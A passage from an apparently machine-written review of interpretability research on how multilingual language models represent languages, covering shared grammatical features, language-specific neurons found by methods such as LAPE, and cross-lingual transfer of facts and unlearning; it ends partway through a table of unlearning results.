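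Most pairs of directions with no language in common scored near zero. This is weak evidence on its own because, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge, directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly at right angles anyway. The exceptions are more interesting because they followed linguistic similarity, so an intervention meant for one language might also affect related languages. Adding these directions changed the scores of possible next words but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. The study used vectors from the input and output ends of the models' computation, so it bears more on how a model selects a language than on the concepts in its middle layers.

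### Grammatical features shared between languages

Grammar provides a test of properties more abstract than "book". Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for number, gender, tense and similar properties in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

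x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each direction v is a feature, and the number f is how active it is. Training keeps most of these numbers at zero, which encourages each feature to stand for one property.

For each language and property, the team trained a classifier on middle-layer activations and estimated which 32 features influenced it most. They measured the overlap between languages as the number of features common to their lists divided by the number that appear on any of them. Two lists sharing 21 features would have an overlap of 21/43, or 49%. The overlap reached about 50% for some properties. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

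Removing every feature that appeared on at least two languages' lists cut the average accuracy of Llama's classifiers to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so a small number of features common to many languages seem to account for most of the drop.

The researchers trained these classifiers themselves, and Llama doesn't use them. To test the model's own behaviour, Brinkmann and colleagues set one shared feature to an extreme value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a translation from present to past tense, or from singular to plural, with few side effects on other properties, but for some properties it often failed. The team had to tune the strength of the change for each property and language, usually to values that the model never reaches by itself, and the output sometimes broke down. Some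 features with a large effect on the classifiers also had little effect on the text.

The degree of sharing may be somewhat overstated, because the autoencoder learned its features mainly from English text and was less likely to learn ones specific to Turkish. The team did check that it could reconstruct activations from other languages well.

A shared feature for "feminine" doesn't make nouns interchangeable across languages. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German ("Brücke") but masculine in French ("pont"). If an activation copied from a German run into a French one included the gender, it would give the French article the wrong form. The model can use the same feature in both languages, but it has to learn separately for each language which nouns are feminine.

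Autoencoders can also miss information that the model uses. When Qian and Scherrer patched whole activations in Gemma, 76–97% of outputs switched to English at the layer where the effect began. When they instead changed the features their autoencoder associated with the languages, English outputs stayed at 0–5%. Failing to find a shared feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information, although finding one is good evidence that it exists.

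### Tracing the computation with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one layer. A transcoder describes a step of the computation, by learning to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input through a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of any later layer as well. If h is the input to the block at layer l, the features' activations are

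z_l = ReLU(W_l h_l + b_l)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The predicted output of the block at layer m is

m̂ = c_m + Σ D_(l→m) z_l, summed over all layers l up to m

where each matrix D holds the features' contributions to that layer. Researchers can then hold the attention patterns and other non-linear parts fixed, and calculate how much each feature adds to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, which links the words of the prompt through intermediate features to the predicted word.

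In 2025 Anthropic used attribution graphs to compare how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) says that research revealed language-independent reasoning with identifiable intermediate concepts.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* applies the method to small models trained for the purpose on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main ones have 12 layers, and English makes up between 20% and 90% of their training text. For each feature, the researchers counted how many of the text sequences that activated it came from each language. If p_k is the share from language k, the feature's multilingual score is

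score = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log 5

A feature active only in French text scores 0, one split evenly between French and German scores 0.43, and one split evenly between all five languages scores 1. The average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English. A model trained on only the other four languages showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers didn't show this pattern.

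This score measures where a feature is active, not what it represents. A feature for full stops would score close to 1, and because the average gives more weight to features that are active more often, features like this could affect it considerably. The attribution graphs are better evidence because they identify the features that led to a particular word. In prompts that listed the days of the week or the seasons, features in the middle layers formed clusters common to several languages, while clusters in the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language. Articles and similar words mostly had language-specific circuits throughout, which fits Schut and colleagues' earlier finding that grammatical words don't appear in English in the middle layers.

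The researchers could also suppress one output language and substitute another by changing a few frequently active features near the end of the model. Like the patching results, this suggests that language can vary while the content stays the same. The graphs are simplified, however. They keep only the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output, and they describe the transcoder, which only approximates the feed-forward blocks.

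### Code, arithmetic, pictures and sound

If a model represents translations similarly because they mean the same thing, it might do the same for other kinds of input. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps different kinds of input into one space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. They also propose that this space is easiest to interpret in terms of the dominant kind of training data, usually English text. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain combines meaning from sight, hearing and the other senses.

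Their similarity tests partly support this. In the middle layers, English sentences were closer to their Chinese translations than to unrelated Chinese sentences, even in BLOOM, a model without a dominant training language. The activation for "5+3" was closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other values. A sentence such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was closer to a logical description of the sale than to the same description with the names swapped, so the match doesn't depend only on shared words.

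Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models use this common space. To change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text, they subtracted Llama-3's activation for "bad" from its activation for "good", or the reverse, and added the result while the model was writing. They compared English words with the equivalent words in the language of the text. Higher scores mean more positive text:

| Language of the text | Unsteered | Towards negative, same-language words | Towards negative, English words | Towards positive, same-language words | Towards positive, English words |
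|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

The team concludes that English words steer the text about as well as words in its own language. But this experiment is weak evidence of a common space, because neither steers the text much. In seven of the eight cases, the shift was smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs, and the Chinese words for "good" and "bad" moved the text in the wrong direction when the aim was to make it more positive.

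The other interventions had larger effects. In arithmetic, the team used a direction computed from English number words to change which numeral Llama wrote next. Llama would normally complete "4=1+" with "3", but after the intervention it wrote "2+1". At the best intervention strength, this kind of change succeeded in over 90% of 846 sums. After "4=1+2", the model has to add 1 to make the sum correct, however the 2 got there, so the main result is the changed numeral. In Python, adding a direction from "end" towards "start" made Llama-2 write the two-argument form of "range" in up to 67% of cases where it would otherwise have used one argument.

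Wu and colleagues showed Chameleon, a model that takes both images and text, a picture containing two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with a vector made from the English word for a third. When asked which colours were in the picture, the model named the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of cases at the best layer. Later layers can therefore use a word's vector at an image position. This doesn't require the image's own vectors to resemble words, since a model that reads both kinds of input might handle a word wherever it appears. Wu and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that the model was not trained on such mixtures. In LLaVA, which also takes images and text, the vocabulary word closest to the vector for a patch of pure colour was the correct colour word only a little over 20% of the time, even in the best layers. In an audio model, intervening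 with English animal names shifted answers in the expected direction when the model was asked whether a recorded animal was a mammal.

Yuan and Su compared several formats directly. They wrote 18 kinds of reasoning, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", as English, Chinese and French prose, as Python, as mathematical notation and as structured steps. They copied the activation at the last token from one format into a run on another, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. These are the ranges for five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, averaged over layers:

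| Copied from → into | Top ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| English prose → mathematics | 65–73% |
| English prose → Chinese prose | 27–50% |
| Code → mathematics | 14–35% |
| English prose → code | 16–22% |

Yuan and Su suggest that the important boundary is between declarative formats, which state how things are, and procedural ones, which give steps to carry out. That would explain why English exchanges activations with mathematics better than with code. But it doesn't explain why, in every model, English exchanged activations less well with Chinese than with mathematics, since English and Chinese prose are both declarative.

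It is also unclear what the measure captures. A patch scores well if it leaves the output unchanged, whether or not it transfers any meaning. Each text already included its conclusion, so the next token mostly depends on what tends to follow a finished statement in that format. The formats also don't match as closely as translations do. In one example, the English version is about rain and wet ground, but the mathematical version has only the letters P and Q.

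The same problem affects their attempt to isolate the common part of the activations. They found ten directions that distinguish the 18 kinds of reasoning across formats, and replaced only those. This preserved 90–96% of the top ten tokens, compared with 44–56% when they replaced the whole activation. Replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%. Yuan and Su argue that their directions, unlike random ones, carry information about the reasoning, because deleting them changes the output. But in four of the five models, deleting them changed the output far less than deleting five directions that distinguish the formats did. If the model barely uses a direction to choose the next token, replacing it will preserve the output whether or not the formats share a code.

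A better test would put in a different concept and check that the answer changes to match, as Dumas and colleagues did with "book" and "lemon". Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did something similar for tasks in which Llama-3-8B has to infer a relation from examples. They corrupted the examples and then restored about 70 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions from a clean run. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. When they took the values for those 70 or so dimensions from a run on a different relation, the answers moved towards that relation. But they warn that replacing activations in this way can steer a model without identifying the directions it ordinarily computes with.

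## Neurons that respond to particular languages

The patching experiments suggest that a model can use a concept from one language in place of the same concept from another. But LLMs also contain neurons that are active mainly for one or a few languages, and these are the main evidence against a language-free code. If a neuron's activity depends on the language of the text, the residual stream it reads from must contain information about the language.

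### Finding them by entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common way of finding these neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through several LLMs and counted a neuron as active on a token if its value was above zero. If p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, then

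q_k = p_k / Σ p_j

LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of French tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of English, Chinese and Japanese. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.83 for French and 0.056 for each of the others. The entropy of these four values is about 0.63 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron equally active in all four languages has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

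The division discards the overall level of activity, so a neuron active on 3% of French tokens and 0.2% of tokens in each other language would also score 0.63. Tang and colleagues excluded neurons that were rarely active. In Llama-2-70B, a neuron had to be active on at least 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. The neuron above would fail this test, but one active on 60% of French tokens and 4% of tokens in each other language would pass with the same score. The researchers then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

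A neuron with a low LAPE score can respond to more than one language. For example, a neuron active on 60% of both French and Spanish tokens and on 4% of tokens in each of two other languages scores 0.93. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE treats such neurons as language-specific if their scores are low enough. In Llama-2-70B, the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, but only about 23,000 of these neurons are distinct, so each neuron is counted for 1.5 languages on average. English has 836, and each of the other languages has between 4,980 and 6,154.

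### Switching them off

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. These are some of the results for Llama-2-70B:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
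| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Performance in each language fell most when the team removed that language's neurons, but removing the French neurons hurt Spanish nearly as much as removing the Spanish ones. The separation between languages looked clearer when the team measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the actual next tokens.

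One of the team's examples suggests that switching off a language's neurons disrupts the language of an answer more than its content. They switched off the model's simplified Chinese neurons and asked it, in simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. The answer mixed traditional characters with English, including a whole English sentence, but it was still about a climber who felt excited at the top.

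Most of the neurons were near the two ends of the model. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each. The similarity between translations followed the opposite pattern, rising in the early layers and falling in the late ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the early neurons help convert each language into a common space and the late ones help convert the result into words.

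Even 100 language-specific neurons in a layer are enough to rule out a language-free code there. If a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 4% of the others, finding it active once multiplies the odds of French over any other language by 15. A few more such readings would identify the language. Llama-2-70B therefore probably has no language-free layer, although its middle layers come closest.

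Language-specific neurons are distributed differently in newer models. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to four models and 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of these neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the early layers. This is consistent with a language-specific output stage but provides little evidence of a matching input stage.

### Preferring a language and being needed for it

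A neuron can be active mostly on Vietnamese text without contributing much to what the model does with Vietnamese. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore select neurons by their contribution to the output. Their method divides the model's output score among the neurons by working backwards through the layers. It then picks neurons whose contributions in one language are concentrated in a few examples, and tests them by setting them to zero. They compared this with LAPE and with random neurons in Llama-2-7B, using a multiple-choice test in each of three languages:

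| Neurons set to zero | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Vietnamese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, random control | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| English, by CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Chinese, random control | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons did not lower the Vietnamese score, while removing CRANE's took it below the 25% expected from guessing. But CRANE's neurons aren't very specific. Removing the Vietnamese ones also reduced the margin over guessing by about half for English and two-thirds for Chinese. Removing the English ones eliminated a larger share of that margin for Chinese and Vietnamese than for English. Removing the Chinese ones lowered the Chinese score less than removing random neurons did.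 Le and Li call the specialisation selective but "non-exclusive", which seems to overstate how selective the English and Chinese neurons are. Many of these neurons may just help to answer questions in any language.

LAPE may also have performed poorly because the test was multiple choice. The model only had to choose an option, so removing neurons that matter mainly for writing Vietnamese could have little effect on its score.

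*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the idea of comparing activity between languages but uses the neuron's full range of values. Suppose a neuron's value is always near 3 on English text and near 1 on text in other languages. It is active on every token, so LAPE gives it the highest possible entropy and misses it. The newer method measures how much the distributions p_k and p_j for two languages overlap:

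overlap = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_j(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never coincide. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and selects the neuron if every overlap between the groups is small. The smaller group can contain one language or several.

The researchers tested these neurons by replacing each one's value with its average over the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, this harmed the model's prediction of Wikipedia text in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as doing the same to LAPE's neurons, and it had almost no effect on other languages. Averaging moves these neurons a long way because they were chosen for having very different values in different languages. To check whether the size of the move alone caused the damage, the researchers moved random neurons by the same number of standard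 deviations, which had only about 1% of the effect.

The two methods give very different results for English and Chinese. LAPE found 61 English neurons in this model, and replacing their values did not measurably harm its English. The newer method's English neurons had a large effect on the model's English, and most of them had negative average values on English text, which LAPE counts as inactive. About 93% of the neurons the newer method linked to Chinese were also linked to another language, usually Japanese. Replacing the values of the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese seriously harmed the model's performance in both languages.

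The number of "Chinese neurons" found in a model depends a good deal on the rule used to select them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE's results depend heavily on its thresholds. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared LAPE with a rule based on each neuron's highest values and found that the two selected largely different neurons.

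### Language or script

Some of these neurons may respond to a writing system. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters, then used LAPE to list the neurons specific to each version. In Llama-3.2-1B, generally under 30% of the neurons on either list were on both. The lists for the converted text also shared almost no neurons with the English list, so the Latin alphabet alone doesn't explain which neurons respond. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the lists much less than changing the script did.

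Verma and colleagues found the same separation in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate the converted text reasonably well. They conclude that multilingual models don't have a unified interlingua. That goes further than the evidence, because LAPE selects the neurons that differ most between languages. Even if those neurons change with the script, the rest of the model could still represent the meaning the same way. If the specialised neurons mostly handle spelling, we'd expect a model to use different ones for each version of a Hindi sentence and still translate both correctly.

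Other results are consistent with script playing a role. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, which they suggest is because the languages share characters. Gurgurov and colleagues found more neurons for languages in non-Latin scripts, and these neurons overlapped little with those for other languages. Relatedness seems to matter too, since Swedish and Danish shared well over half of their neurons. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work on models such as BLOOM in which similar languages didn't share many neurons.

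### Output language, understanding and content

The best-supported claim about these neurons is that they help determine the output language. Llama-2-70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their average level for Indonesian text, the share rose to 99%, while the rated quality of the answers hardly changed (4.16 before and 4.28 after).

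Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a different language from the question. They asked it six simple questions in each of 21 languages, switched off the neurons for the question's language, and added the average activity of another language's neurons. At best, the model answered in the intended language 55% of the time. When they switched off the English neurons without choosing a replacement language, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian.

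Their examples also suggest that the choice of language can affect the content. When they asked the model in German how it was, it answered in Japanese that it was well. But when they asked in Russian where it was from and forced the answer into German, it answered "Germany", and when they asked its name in French and forced the answer into Korean, it gave a Korean name. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens. The neurons also don't need to store these facts to have this effect, since a model that has begun a sentence in German will probably assign a high probability to "Germany" as the way to finish it.

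Models may use separate mechanisms to switch into a language and out of it. In the distribution-aware experiments, English neurons with positive average activations on English text switched output into English in 96% of attempts, but switched it from English to another language in only 15%. English neurons with negative averages switched output out of English in 75% of attempts, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons.

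The neurons' contribution to understanding the input is less clear. Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages with those languages' LAPE neurons set to zero. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which needs no written answer. The other was to find the answer to a question in a passage and write it out.

| | Judging sentences, Hindi (% correct) | Finding answers, Hindi (word overlap) | Finding answers, Chinese (word overlap) |
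|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.0 | 64.1 | 77.5 |
| Language's neurons set to zero | 74.4 | 49.9 | 63.2 |

Mondal and colleagues report that setting neurons to zero raises perplexity without a matching fall in task performance. For LAPE's neurons, this is true when the model judges sentences but not when it writes answers. The difference suggests these neurons matter more for producing a language than for understanding it.

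The distribution-aware neurons seem to matter somewhat for understanding as well. Replacing their values lowered accuracy on multiple-choice reading questions by 4.9 points in the target language and left average accuracy in the other languages unchanged. The drop was about 22% of the model's margin over guessing, so the model kept most of its ability to read the language.

If these neurons contained what a model needs to do tasks in a language, strengthening them should improve its performance on those tasks. When Mondal and colleagues set them to their average values for the target language, accuracy in judging sentences changed by at most a point in either direction. Training only these neurons worked no better than training random ones. Both tests are weaker than they seem, because setting a Hindi neuron to a fixed average also erases whatever it was signalling about the particular word,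 and the Hindi neurons were trained on English examples.

Gurgurov and colleagues added the averages to the neurons' existing values instead of replacing them, and did no training on the tasks. They report mostly neutral effects or modest gains, up to 10–20%. The gains were more consistent in translation and question answering than in tasks that only require choosing an answer. Some of the gain in translation may have come from the model writing in the right language more often.

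### Neurons for a culture

Some neurons seem to respond to content associated with a language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected text on the values, proverbs, customs and literature of six cultures and applied the entropy method to cultures instead of languages. From the resulting culture neurons, they excluded every neuron that LAPE had already assigned to the culture's language, which left 56.7% on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off only the remaining neurons had about 76.3% of the effect of switching off all the culture neurons, measured by perplexity on text from the same culture.

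They conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language. But they paired each culture with one language and identified the language neurons from Wikipedia alone, so a neuron that responds to informal German, or to German poetry, could be counted as a neuron for German culture. English text about German customs would be a better test. They also report that no culture neuron was shared by all six cultures, but the method almost guarantees this result. It selects neurons with low entropy, and a neuron equally active for all six cultures has the highest possible entropy.

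### Neurons that every language needs

LAPE discards the neurons that many languages use, which are the most relevant to a common code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for these neurons in 20 models using English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They used "neuron" more broadly, to mean any row or column of a model's parameter matrices. A neuron belonged to a language if removing it changed the model's output by more than a set amount for sentences in that language. Neurons that belonged to all six languages were called "shared". Any other neuron that belonged to a language was called "exclusive" to it, even if it also belonged to four others.

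Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. The number of shared neurons relative to exclusive ones rose from one generation of a model to the next, and within model families it correlated strongly with multilingual ability (0.92). To compare their importance, Chen and colleagues divided the rise in perplexity from removing each group by the number of neurons in it:

importance = (rise from removing shared / number shared) / (rise from removing exclusive / number exclusive)

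In older models such as Qwen1.5, the two groups mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than removing the other group. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought that isn't tied to any language.

The method itself could produce some of this difference. A neuron with a very large effect will pass the threshold in all six languages, while one with a borderline effect may pass in only one or two, so the shared group tends to contain the neurons with the largest effects, whatever their function. Some may keep the activations within a workable range or handle punctuation. Removing those would ruin text in any language, but it would not show how the model represents meaning. The change between generations is harder to explain this way, although newer models may rely more heavily on a few such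 neurons.

### Whether they count against a shared code

A system with a common code in the middle still has to read and write particular languages, so it should contain neurons specific to them. DLT, the Esperanto system, had separate components for analysing English and generating French. Language-specific neurons therefore don't rule out a shared or interchangeable code.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, tested more directly whether some neurons move text into and out of a common space. A feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons,

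output = Σ αᵢ vᵢ

where αᵢ is a neuron's activation and vᵢ is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. In the first 20 layers of Llama-3-8B, they looked for neurons whose vectors moved the activations for another language towards an average of that language and English. In the last 12 layers, they looked for neurons that moved activations towards the language's own average.

They then set the top 1,000 neurons of the first kind, about 0.2% of the model's neurons, to zero. Normally, the model's representation of an English sentence is much more similar to that of its Japanese translation than to that of an unrelated Japanese sentence. With these neurons off, most of that difference disappeared, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. The effect was weaker for Dutch and Italian, whose representations start closer to English.

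This is good evidence that some early neurons help to put translations in similar places. But the division into an input and an output stage is partly built into the method, because Tezuka and Inoue chose which layers to search for each kind of neuron. The input neurons also weren't very language-specific. The lists for Dutch and Italian shared 75% of their combined neurons, and those for Japanese and Korean shared 51%. Models may use much of the same machinery to process input in different languages, which could explain why LAPE finds so few early neurons in newer models.

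On balance, language-specific neurons look more like parts of the input and output stages than parts of separate internal codes. They are scarcest in the layers where the model represents translations most similarly, they strongly affect the output language, and removing them often leaves the content recognisable. The main weakness is that the counts by layer come from LAPE, which misses neurons that differ between languages only in how strongly they activate, and the middle layers could contain many of these.

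Researchers could test for a separate French code by looking for middle-layer neurons that a model needs for reasoning about French text but not for reading or writing French. Suppose that switching off a group of these neurons makes the model fail arithmetic problems in French, while it still solves the same problems in English, translates the French problems accurately and writes fluent French. That would be strong evidence of a separate French code. If the model has a shared code, switching off middle-layer neurons should affect both languages, and any impairment limited to French should also appear in translation from French or in written French.

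*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* includes part of such a test. Replacing the values of one language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 9.4 points in that language and by 0.2 points in the others. But the researchers changed neurons throughout the model at once, so the model could have become worse at reading the problem, solving it or writing out the solution.

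## Knowledge and reasoning that do not carry across languages

If a model kept its facts and made its inferences only in a language-agnostic code, anything it learned or inferred in one language would be available in every language it reads and writes. Models often fall short of this. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain et al., 2025) gives the example of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation founded in 1992. Gemini-2.5-Flash gives the right year when asked in Hindi but often gets it wrong when asked in Hebrew.

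There are three possible explanations:

- **storage**: the model learned the fact only in a form tied to Hindi;
- **input**: the model has the fact in a shared form, but the Hebrew question doesn't lead to it;
- **output**: the model retrieves the fact but fails to express it in Hebrew.

A correct answer in Hebrew is also ambiguous, because the training data might have contained the fact in both languages. A good test needs facts that probably appeared in only one of them.

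### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) took facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One was the German article on Tobias Meister, the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. They used Gemini to write questions from these articles, had people check them, and translated the 384 that remained into the other 11 languages. Models had to answer from memory. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answered correctly in the target languages.

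| Model | Correct in both languages (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 |

These scores probably overstate how well the models transfer knowledge between languages. The average seems to include the source language, where success is automatic, and without it Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score would be about 62%. A model's training data may also have included some of the facts in other languages, from sources outside Wikipedia.

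Transfer depended heavily on the pair of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred 100% of its knowledge from German to Indonesian (though there were only 16 German questions), but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. German and Indonesian aren't related, but they share the Latin alphabet. Direction also mattered, as transfer averaged 78.6% from Hindi and 59.6% into Hindi. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), another test of factual transfer, also found that models often did worse from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Similarly, translation scores depended more on the target language than on the source.

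Larger models know more facts, but they don't necessarily transfer a larger share of them. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, separated the two by asking 20 models each question ten times in each language. If s is the share of correct answers to a question in the source language and t is the share in the target languages, they found the slope m that best fits

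t = m × s

A slope of 1, reported as a score of 100, means that the model does equally well in the source and target languages. Accuracy in the target languages rose from 18.0% with GPT-OSS-20B to 25.4% with GPT-OSS-120B, but only because the larger model was more accurate in the source languages. The slope stayed at about 0.82.

Facts also behaved differently from reasoning. These are the average scores across the 20 models:

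| Test | Languages with the same script | Languages with different scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (ECLeKTic) | 79.1 | 61.7 |
| School mathematics (MGSMv2) | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning, multiple choice (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 79.0 | 80.9 |

The median score on mathematics rose from 90 in an older group of models to 97 in a newer group, and the median on the multiple-choice test rose from 75 to 93. Bajpai and colleagues call transfer on both nearly solved, but they found no such improvement on ECLeKTic. For the multiple-choice test, the newer group excludes some recent models that fit the older trend better, including Claude Opus 4.7. The team reports that the improvement also holds when they divide the models strictly by date.

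The difficulty seems to be in recalling a specific fact about a person or thing across languages, especially when its name looks different in the two languages. If models had no common code at all, mathematics should transfer as poorly as facts do.

### Missing facts or facts that are hard to reach

Goldman and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash progressively more help:

| Added to the question | Transfer score (%) |
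|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3 |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4 |
| The name of the source language | 70.0 |
| The title of the Wikipedia article, in the source language | 75.8 |
| The relevant passage, in the source language | 96.0 |

The last row makes output failures an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. When given a German passage, the model could nearly always answer in the language of the question, so it could express an answer it had found. The result with the article title is more informative about the other two explanations. The title usually gives only another way to identify the subject, without adding a new fact, yet including it closed more than a third of the gap between the first row and 100%.

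Piratla and colleagues kept the question in the target language but put its names back into the source language, which closed 60–70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. The models could evidently understand the rest of the question and connect it to the fact. This suggests that the failure occurs at the input stage, specifically in recognising names. It doesn't entirely rule out a storage failure, because a fact the models had linked only to the Hindi spelling of a name would also become available when that spelling appeared.

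To separate these explanations, the team looked at the wrong answers. If the model could not access the date when asked in Hebrew, its guesses should be unrelated to 1992. But Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers averaged 1991.7 over repeated samples, with a spread of 8.4 years. The team then compared ten answers per question in the source language with answers in the target languages, using an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the average vectors for the source and target languages were as close as correct answers usually are to each other. Piratla and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from answers scattering more widely around the right one, not from missing knowledge.

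The 90% figure is probably too high. The target average pools 11 languages, so errors in different languages can cancel out. An embedding may also barely distinguish two years or two names, and a model could guess a date around 1990 from the kind of organisation Kreeda Bharti is. When the team turned off random sampling, Gemini answered 1986 every time, which they attribute to a distortion caused by that setting.

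Two other results support their view. When the answer was a year, which can be checked exactly, the model's majority answers in two languages agreed more often if it was more consistent in the source language. Adding five translations of each question also raised the share that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in both languages from 23.7% to 35.7%, and the share for GPT-5 from 50.9% to 54.8%. None of the translations used the source language's script, so they couldn't give the model the original name. If a fact were available only through Hindi, adding the question in Korean shouldn't make it easier to recall.

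*Paths Not Taken* (2025) uses the logit lens to check whether the correct English answer appears in a model's middle layers when the question is in another language. In some cases the answer appears but the late layers translate it wrongly, which is an output failure. In others it never appears, and better translation in the late layers doesn't help. The paper's explanation for these cases is that the question doesn't sufficiently activate the components that recall facts for English prompts, which is an input failure. However, the test detects only English words, so it could miss an answer that the model had retrieved in another form.

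### Forgetting a fact in one language

Unlearning provides a reverse test, because if a model has only one copy of a fact, removing it through English should also remove it from Hindi. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, used invented facts about fictional authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with the Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. They measured forgetting with a p-value from a test comparing a model's answers with those of a reference model. A high p-value means the test finds no clear difference, and they counted anything above 0.1 as forgotten.

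Most of the unlearning methods they tried failed to pass this threshold even within English, so their failure in other languages says little about shared storage. The exception was UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck developed themselves. It finds the directions in the model's weights that matter most for the facts and removes them. These are its results for Llama 3:

| Language tested | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi | Unlearned in romanised Hindi |
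|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 | 0.072 |
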